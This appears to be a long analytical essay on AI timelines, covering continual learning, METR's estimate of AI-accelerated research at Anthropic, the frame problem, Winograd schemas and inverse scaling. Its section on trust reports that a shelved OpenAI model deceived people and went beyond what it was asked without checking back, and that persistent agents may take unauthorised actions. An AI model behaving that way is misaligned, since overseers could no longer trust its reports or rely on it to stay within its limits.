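Models compare better with people than they first seem to, because they may have less need to move what they learn into long-term memory. People have to do this because they can keep only a few things in mind at once, but a model with two million tokens of context can hold about 25 novels' worth of text.

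This argument is fairly convincing for facts but much less so for skills. Patel's saxophone students could read 25 novels' worth of advice and still play badly. Retraining could supply skills that thousands of customers need, but probably not the skill of reading one laboratory's slides, because one laboratory produces very little training data. The agent also has to judge what to write down before it knows what the next job will be, and later to notice which note applies, which is the problem of relevance again. One could test this by following an agent with fixed weights through several months in one job. If it stops improving once it has written down the basic facts, while a new employee keeps improving, then notes are not an adequate substitute.

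### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The claim about faster research now has some direct evidence from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not try out the unreleased models.

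Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is AECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the increase.

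METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

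Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers speed up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this largely on trust. They can examine the benchmark trend but not most of the reasons for attributing it to AI. Even full publication might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

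### Whether faster research would find a missing idea

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) If compute grows no faster than before, the algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace to double. If compute supplied a share s of the earlier growth, they have to improve (2 − s)/(1 − s) times as fast. This factor is 2.5 if the share was a third and 3 if it was a half, which matches Cotra's rough range.

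Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments that use compute. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of each, so labour has to rise by the square of the required factor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that labour must rise 4 to 9 times, or perhaps 10 now that researchers have used up some of the easier ideas. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

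Cotra worries that these gains could compound quickly. But in the same calculation, ten times the labour only doubles the pace. If the search for a human-like learner also went twice as fast throughout, Sutskever's 5 to 20 years would become 2.5 to 10.

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it might not apply equally to inventing a new way to learn, a task nobody has specified. AI makes ideas easier to test but may do less to help a researcher choose one. Some experiments are also hard to speed up. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* identifies limited compute for experiments and months-long training runs as the two main constraints, though it argues that more efficient algorithms could ease both. A method for learning over months on the job may also take months to test, even if AI writes the code quickly.

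There is a case for expecting more than a doubling. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a chance of over 60% that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but staff described early signs of this. Patel doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve the learning problem, but this objection has less force while people are still doing the research, because they can supply the judgement that models lack and the models can save them a great deal of time.

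### From past gaps to this one

All three claims rest on an inference from experience. Language models used to fail at many things that they now do well, so they will probably overcome their present failings. The record of such predictions gives this inference some weight. Insiders have also recently underestimated progress. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

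But many of the gaps that closed were ones that somebody could turn into a scored test, which gave developers a target to train towards, so they are not a random sample. Continual learning has a less encouraging history. Researchers first observed catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer it is just as inevitable in modern language models. It has outlasted many of the gaps that optimists cite. Early AI also had a run of successes, which misled Simon into a badly wrong forecast in 1965.

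Progress on a particular gap is better evidence that it will close than success at other tasks. If each new model makes better use of its own notes over a long job, that is a good reason to expect the next one to improve too. Success at mathematics is a much weaker reason, because a model can solve a hard problem in one session without remembering anything the next day.

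## The view that the real obstacle lies outside the model or on no list

The critics and the optimists disagree mostly about how soon researchers will remove a few known weaknesses of language models. But the real obstacle may be something else. The slowest step may lie outside the model, with the people and organisations that have to use it. Or the obstacle may be one that nobody has named, since a difficulty that everyone discusses would hardly be a surprise.

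### Adoption, tacit knowledge and institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the slow step is outside the model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its largest economic effects to take decades. They distinguish inventing new methods, such as language models, from developing products and spreading them through the economy. Their argument is mainly about products and their spread, so they think it holds however fast the methods improve.

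For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by electrifying their existing factories. The gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring and training workers.

Where mistakes can cause serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption further. The company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so its predictions in those tests partly relied on doctors' own conclusions.

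Narayanan and Kapoor also stress tacit knowledge, which is what people in an organisation know but nobody has written down. A model can't learn it by reading, so developers may have to repeat a cycle of trial and correction in every industry and, for complex work, in every organisation. Firms may also refuse to share sensitive data with AI companies. The blogger theahura answers in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that a company can pay people to let it record them at work, then add the recordings to the next training run. This should work for skills that many people share, but it works less well for the habits of a single office, which produce few recordings and may change before the next model comes out.

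The obstacle posed by tacit knowledge lies partly in the model. New employees face the same unwritten rules and learn most of them within months. If a model could do that, tacit knowledge would delay it about as much as it delays a new employee. This part of the argument is therefore Patel's complaint about continual learning, described from the employer's point of view.

The other delays would remain even with a perfect model, and they don't much resemble the frame problem. Electric motors worked while factory owners were still learning how to use them, whereas Dennett's R2D1 never got into the room. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about AI's effects, and it can be true even if the optimists are right about AI's abilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they suggested that readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood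 that view.

The evidence since then is mixed. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Most forecasters had expected people to use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. However, most forecasters had correctly predicted that there would still be no large effects on GDP or employment. These results fit a spread of AI over decades, but also one in which the large effects are only a few years behind.

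In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. Even then, he argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still held in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that human and organisational change would limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's capabilities would.

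### Trust as an obstacle

A capable model is of limited use if its developer doesn't trust it enough to release it. OpenAI had this problem twice in the second half of 2026. In August it announced a pause in some model work over safety concerns. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company stopped certain training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used the time to tighten isolation and monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that days earlier, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down.

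In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that the model was designed to do more complex tasks without human help. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that it had also become more persistent, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it uses isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections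 against misuse and misalignment after release.

Persistence and obedience are hard to balance because they conflict in ordinary work. An agent that keeps trying after its first approach fails will finish more jobs, but it may try something nobody authorised. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up disk space without mentioning the backups, a colleague's folder or the security logs. A full list of things to leave alone would be about as tedious to write as a list of frame axioms. A sensible employee works out from context which unstated limits apply. This is the problem of relevance again, and it gets worse as agents get access to more systems. Deception is a different fault, because a model that hides what it did has done more than overlook a limit.

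So far the delays have been short. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after it had planned to release the model it shelved. Trust would look more like a serious obstacle if each more capable model took longer to make safe than the one before. Two delays at one company are too few to show such a trend.

### An obstacle on no list

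Continual learning already has textbooks and forecasts devoted to it, and companies are working on it. One could argue that this alone makes it a poor analogue of the frame problem, and that the real analogue would be something researchers will notice only after they have dealt with everything they now worry about.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this view when they compare AI research to climbing a mountain with false summits. For decades, researchers assumed that a machine that could pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for a person, would be humanlike in important ways and could automate many complex tasks. Language models can now arguably pass, but they only partly meet those expectations. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped found AI, hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months. They already had programmable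 computers, so they thought only the software was missing. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that today's supposed last step may also be several steps. For instance, there may be no single algorithm that learns from few examples in every setting.

The warning is reasonable, but an obstacle that researchers have already listed can still resemble the frame problem. The narrow problem of non-effects did surprise researchers, but the problem of relevance, which Bar-Hillel had named at the start, lasted longer. So continual learning remains a candidate even though it is on everyone's list.

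The claim that some unlisted obstacle exists is also hard to test, since nothing could refute it until someone builds a system that can do everything people do. Researchers could test a narrower version by listing the weaknesses they know of and writing down what a system without them should be able to do, such as hold an accounting job for a year. If a later system passed a test for each weakness and still failed at the job, the list was missing something. If most of the failures that users reported in 2028 fitted the headings of a list written in 2026, the list was probably good. The headings would have to be narrow, because almost any failure fits under "poor generalisation".

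Until someone does this, the argument mainly supports a wider margin of error. Suppose a forecaster who considers only known obstacles gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years and a 90% chance within ten. She then allows a 20% chance of an unlisted obstacle that would delay it beyond ten years. Her chances fall to 40% and 72%. The date by which she is 90% confident of AGI moves much later, because futures without the obstacle total only 80%, and the rest must come from futures in which someone eventually overcomes it.

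Surprises can also be favorable. Few people expected in-context learning before GPT-3, and a realistic margin of error must allow for more discoveries like it.

### How forecasters handle it

Forecasters usually extrapolate from past progress. Christian Henning's *Continual Learning* (2025) discusses an attempt to score AI on a standard list of human mental abilities, in which long-term memory storage scored about zero. Other abilities have trends to extrapolate, but Henning sees no measurable progress in this one. He concludes that if AGI requires continual learning, any confident timeline for AGI is an illusion.

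This is a good argument against confidence, including confidence that AGI is far away. But a zero may mean that the test is too hard to show early progress. A success rate that rises from 0.01% to 0.1% has grown tenfold but still rounds to zero. Famous open problems in mathematics were such a test. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers that Todd cites, the median guess was that AI would not solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI had no record on these problems to extrapolate from, but it was improving on easier ones, and by Todd's account it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. For continual learning, an easier test might be how much an agent's notes from one job help with the next.

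Even where there is a trend, it can mislead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the time horizon that the best model would reach by the end of the year. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds about half the time. The best measured model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

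By early March the forecast was out of date. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after the release of the previous record holder. The measurement was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few long tasks left that models couldn't do. But the model had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra's new guess for December was over 100 hours, well above the earlier range of 15 to 40, which had allowed for some acceleration but not nearly enough.

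The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its scenario *AI 2027* depicted AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within that year. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They admitted that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need,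 or whether any finite one would be enough.

METR's report on Anthropic then changed their minds. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used it to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even under their most aggressive model. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, whereas Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They calculate that AI's effect on the pace of research is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

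This is a large revision to base mostly on one report, especially one whose main figures are rough estimates. Lifland and colleagues also looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion, so it is hard to know how far to trust the corrected version.

The new forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it leaves out the kind of delay that OpenAI had just imposed on itself. It also allows for unlisted obstacles only indirectly, by extending past trends. Those trends reflect the obstacles that researchers overcame along the way, so extending them in effect assumes that the next obstacles will be about as hard, and can't show whether a much harder one is coming.

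### Errors in both directions

AI forecasts have erred in both directions, so adding years to every confident forecast is a poor correction. Simon's failed prediction, which people often have in mind when they compare today's AI with that of the 1960s, may seem to justify it. But Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress the most and that AI researchers had also underestimated it. Company leaders had somewhat overestimated it, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. In the 1960s, Bar-Hillel erred in the opposite direction from Simon when he wrote that no imaginable program could work out the meaning of "pen".

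The size of the error seems to depend on the kind of task. A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now estimates around 20 times. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he thinks time horizons are a third to a half as long as on METR's. Simon's prediction was about all human work, most of which looks even less like an easily checked software task. Forecasters have been too cautious about coding and mathematics, but this is weak evidence that they are too cautious about other work.

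## Whether language models have overcome the frame problem and common sense

Any prediction drawn from the comparison with the frame problem depends on how that problem ended. Logicians found compact rules for what an action leaves unchanged, but a chatbot doesn't use those rules to answer a question about a painted chair. Language models came from a different line of work, which mostly avoids the situation where the problem arose.

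### How a trained model avoids frame axioms

A classical robot keeps a database of sentences about the present and has to decide after each action which sentences to revise. Most programs used what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, revising the entries about things the action obviously changes and leaving the rest alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this can go wrong. A robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and updates the cup's position. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the database still lists the spoon as being in the cupboard.

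A language model has no such database. If someone in a story paints a chair blue and later carries it into the garden, the sentence about the paint stays in the context window as the story continues. When asked what colour the chair is, the model works out the answer from the whole text, using what it learned in pretraining about what changes when an object is moved. The same training covers spoons that move with cups, and nobody had to list pots of paint as an exception.

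Language models select what is relevant partly through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network scores the earlier tokens in the window and draws information from them in proportion to their scores. Training sets the weights that produce the scores, so a question about colour can draw heavily on "painted blue" and hardly at all on the garden. In the standard design, the network still processes everything in the window, as Dennett's R2D1 did, but it does so in parallel and doesn't have to prove that each item is irrelevant.

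Relying on trained tendencies instead of proofs removes the need for frame axioms, but it doesn't guarantee correct answers. A trained tendency can fail where a proof would not, so one has to test how well models handle the wider problem of relevance.

### A benchmark based on the frame problem

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 12 models on the frame problem, one of them in two versions. Each model played a guide in a city where ten things were happening, including children playing in a square, an apartment building close to collapse, late trains and mimosa in bloom. The model had to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones and suggest a route to the library for a user. It then had to allow for a closed path near a café and a further trip by train to a museum.

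A second task concerned the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols can have meaning for a system that only relates them to other symbols. The models answered questions about an invented object, a "kluben", described as warm, soft, elastic and light-absorbing. One question was what story they would build around it.

Each model answered each prompt five times without seeing any examples, and GPT-4o graded the answers on six criteria worth ten points each. On the frame task, OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best small open model scored 28, and several others scored close to zero. All four large models scored higher on the kluben task than on the frame task.

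Oka concludes that some models are beginning to give substantial answers to both problems. The evidence is weak. GPT-4o graded its own answers as well as the other models', and no person checked the grades. The prompt gives no locations relative to the library, so there is no correct route. It also includes the closed path from the start, so no model had to revise an earlier answer. Above all, the prompt supplies the ten candidate facts. Bar-Hillel had asked how a machine would pick out a few relevant facts from millions, which is much harder than sorting a list of ten.

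### Frame, ramification and qualification errors

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tested language models on puzzles with definite answers. Trucks, crates or blocks move over a sequence of up to 19 actions, and the model must work out what is true at the end. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 made mistakes that closely resembled the frame problem and two related problems from classical AI. The ramification problem is how to account for an action's many indirect effects. The qualification problem is that an action usually depends on more preconditions than anyone can list.

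- In frame errors, a model changed the state of an object that the action had nothing to do with, or failed to update one that the action had changed.
- In a typical ramification error, someone lifts one block off another and puts it on the table. The model recorded that the moved block had nothing on top of it, but missed that the same was now true of the block underneath.
- In qualification errors, a model added a precondition of its own and ruled out an action that was possible, or did not recognise that the stated preconditions were met.

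Wu and Liu's remedy, ProRAC, makes the model write out the state of every object after each action before going on to the next. In a warehouse puzzle, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy at tracking the full state from 74% to 95%. But in a puzzle whose opening description listed every connection between locations, accuracy fell from 80% to 53%, and Wu and Liu suspect that the amount of text caused the drop. Copying every unchanged fact forward brings back something like the original frame problem. The amount of writing grows with the number of objects times the number of actions, so the method is practical for a few crates but not for an office.

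These errors resemble the frame problem more in content than in cause. A person who followed 19 moves without writing them down would also lose track of a crate. The puzzles come from toy domains, one benchmark contained wrong answers that the researchers corrected, and all three models date from 2024. Newer reasoning models do some of this step-by-step work without being told to.

### The Winograd schema challenge

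In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on Winograd's pair of sentences about the permit. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large (the trophy) or too small (the suitcase). Each test question uses one sentence of a pair, chosen at random. A program that relies on clues other than the changed word will give the same answer for both sentences, so it will be right only half the time.

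*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2022) traces progress on the challenge. At the only contest, in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% on a set of related pronoun problems. In 2018, systems built on an early language model called BERT did no better on a version of the test than always guessing the most common answer. In May 2019 Kocijan's team reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another team had reached 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people.

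In *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Browning and LeCun (2023) recall that the challenge's designers thought only a system capable of "thinking in the full-bodied sense" would pass it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted this from the start, and warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever brute-force techniques that did nothing for understanding. Kocijan and colleagues concede that he was right. They had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret pronouns, machines would have to use it too.

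They may have conceded too much. One suspected shortcut is word association. In one sentence, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs to be repaired, and a program could choose the roof just because roofs are repaired more often than trees. But only 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved this way. A program that got all of those right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, well below 90%.

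Memorisation is a more serious worry, since the sentences were online. *WinoWhat* (2025) tested for it by paraphrasing the sentences. Models almost always did worse on the paraphrases, even when the original sentences had not been in their training data. Memorisation therefore can't fully explain the drop, but the models' success did depend partly on the wording.

Passing the test probably showed that models had picked up a good deal of everyday knowledge. It didn't show that they would use this knowledge unprompted, because each question drew attention to the ambiguity. Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder tests, such as carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Agents now do this routinely, which is better evidence of common sense than a high score on a pronoun test.

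### The car wash question

In February 2026 a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking. A later evaluation of 53 models found only five that reliably gave the right answer.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, calls this a clean modern example of the frame problem, because the question never mentions where the car is. The comparison is a good one because the models' answers fail to account for a non-effect, namely that the car stays at home if its owner walks. Dennett's robot R1 made a similar mistake when it overlooked that the bomb would come along with the battery.

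A correct answer is ambiguous too, because a model may say "drive" just because driving seems the safer choice. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, for example, can walk. Their measure, selectivity, is the probability of choosing the constrained option (here, driving) when the constraint applies minus the probability of choosing it when it doesn't. A model that always says "drive" gets every question of the first kind right but has a selectivity of zero. These are the results for four of the ten models and for the human raters:

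| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The best model matched the raters, although the comparison favours the raters because the researchers kept only questions on which most raters agreed. In most of their errors, the models applied a constraint that wasn't there. The exception was questions like the original one, in which an object has to be at the destination. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time.

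Another experiment suggests why. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven models leaned towards walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. Distance shouldn't matter for the car wash, but in every model the preference for walking faded with distance along much the same curve for both errands. The need for the car only shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, so the models treated this decisive fact as one consideration among several.

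In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue that models have the necessary knowledge but don't apply it. They wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as one that involves carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could lead a model to calculate an answer instead of noticing the problem. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided this mistake 54.8% of the time. This rate doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected requests that had fooled a strong model.

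They then took cases in which four of the models had mentioned the problem but gone along with the request anyway, and asked about the physical fact on its own. More than 90% of the answers were right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a model that has mentioned a problem already knows something about it. But it would be surprising if the other models didn't know that slotted spoons leak.

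The two teams disagree about how easy the failure is to fix. Wu and colleagues found that telling models to check first whether a task is feasible helped substantially. Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity. Li and colleagues' result is more informative, because a model can improve its score on a test made up entirely of impossible requests by objecting to every request.

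A fix may also stop working in a longer prompt. Jo raised one model's success rate on the car wash question from 0% to 85% by making it reason in a fixed structure. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same structure had a success rate of 100% in a 10-line prompt but between 0% and 30% in a 60-line one. The result covers only one question, but it fits the third test for an obstacle like the frame problem, that the obstacle gets worse as there is more to sort through. None of these studies covers the models released in autumn 2026.

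### Whether anyone has explained relevance

Models now pick out what is relevant most of the time, but philosophers wanted to know how any system could do this. Some of them argued long before ChatGPT that the problem also arises for neural networks. Fodor asked how a reasoner sets the boundary between what it considers and what it ignores. Training sets this boundary in a language model, but saying so is like saying that evolution set it in people. It explains where the boundary came from but not why it falls where it does.

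A good explanation would let someone predict which questions a model will get wrong. The distance curves are a small step in this direction. A reader can use them to predict that a model that fails at 50 metres will answer correctly once the car wash is far enough away, but they don't show what happens inside the model.

Dreyfus made a related criticism of earlier robots that reacted directly to their surroundings without storing descriptions of them. He thought they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they responded to fixed features and not to what those features meant in context. Language models do some of this when they treat a short distance as a reason to walk, whatever the errand. But the better models usually changed their answers correctly in pairs of questions where, for example, "couch" becomes "lamp", which a system that responded only to fixed features could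 not do.

*Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that the frame problem has returned as a "prediction frame problem", in which models are limited to the data they were trained on. This overstates the limitation, since models could discuss a kluben sensibly after reading one sentence about it. The paper's objection that models cannot keep learning as they go is stronger, but that is a different obstacle.

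More tests may not settle whether language models have human-like abilities or only match shallow patterns. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces this dispute to older disagreements about what language and thought are. In practice, models can largely pick out what is relevant, but nobody has explained how.

### Scale and a change of method

Overcoming the obstacle took both a new method and greater scale. Adding more hand-written knowledge had not been enough for CYC, and the 2016 contestants that relied on such knowledge did no better than chance on new examples. Learning from text replaced that approach, but it also required scale. On Oka's frame task, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about three billion parameters scored 27.8, while a version with about one billion scored 1.8, although both had been trained to follow instructions.

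The frame problem shrank as a by-product of pretraining models to predict text, a method nobody developed to solve it. Little in the research on the problem itself suggested that this would happen. In 2018, Winograd scores showed almost no progress, but a year later machines came close to human performance.

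## How past claims about what language models cannot do have fared

Optimists expect the present gaps in what language models can do to close because past ones did. How far one can trust that inference depends on what critics claimed, how their claims could be tested, and why models overcame the earlier limits. One of the best-documented cases began in January 2020 with a few unfinished sentences.

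### Marcus's prompts for GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient, Gary Marcus tested the model by having it finish sentences he had started. Given four plates with one cookie on each, it put the total at "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". Given someone who grew up in Hamburg, it said the person spoke fluent English. The model got about 20.6% right on a pilot benchmark Marcus had made. He concluded that such systems had no real sense of time, place or causality, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

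GPT-3, a much larger model of the same kind, came out later that year. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, argued that it still had no idea what it was talking about. In one example, they gave GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead."

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 the prompts that earlier models had failed. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he counted between five and seven correct answers to nine of the GPT-2 prompts, and 4.5 correct answers to six of the GPT-3 prompts. He also tried similar questions of his own, to check that OpenAI hadn't added Marcus's examples to the training data.

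Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, replied that some examples had improved but the general problems had not. His co-author Ernest Davis found that Alexander's method was flawed because he had rerun only the prompts the old version got wrong. Suppose two versions each get any given question right 60% of the time, at random. If the first version's failures are rerun on the second, 60% of them will look fixed, although nothing has improved. When Davis reran the full set of questions for GPT-3, he found a much smaller improvement and some backsliding.

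That flaw matters for the size of the improvement in 2022, but not for the eventual outcome. Current models handle Marcus's GPT-2 examples well, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten later pointed out.

Marcus also offered a bet that he and Davis could find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day. He would probably have won, and someone could probably have won a similar bet in early 2026, when most models still recommended walking to the car wash to wash a car. But the bet set no failure rate, so a patient tester could win it against a model that was right 99% of the time.

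### LeCun's object on a table

In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast around the end of 2021, Yann LeCun said that the most intelligent AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. His best-known example from that period is that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun thought that no text explains this, because it is too obvious to write down, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however large the model.

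By 2023, chatbots were answering the question correctly. LeCun's premise may have been nearly true, since few texts state the rule, but many describe trays, carts and removal vans, and a model can pick up the rule from those. Bar-Hillel had made a similar mistake about toy boxes and playpens.

LeCun's broader view, that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world, doesn't depend on this example, because a model can answer a question about a table and still be unable to control a robot that pushes one.

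### The Inverse Scaling Prize

A contest in 2022 looked for something more worrying than a persistent failure, namely tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the results. The organisers received 99 submissions and tested them on models from several companies, with training compute from 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Eleven tasks won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a higher one. Four of the winners give the flavour:

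- Memo Trap asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to continue with "fonder".
- Redefine sets π to 462 and asks for its first digit.
- NeQA adds "not" to ordinary questions, such as whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon.
- Modus Tollens states that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that he has no dog. It then asks whether it follows that he has no pet. Small models answered yes and large ones no.

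Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and still declined steadily on only four. Adding a single worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline on those four.

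Wei and colleagues speculate that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. A small model can do neither task, so it scores at about chance. A medium-sized model can match "beagle" with "dog" but fails to account for the "not", so it does worse than chance. A large enough model accounts for the "not" as well.

The recovery was often incomplete, and PaLM's largest version frequently did no better than its smallest. That comparison is misleading on Modus Tollens, because the correct answer to every question was yes. A small model that tended to say yes to everything would score well without using any logic, so part of the decline may have come from larger models losing that tendency. When the worked example also included its reasoning, PaLM got nearly everything right at every size.

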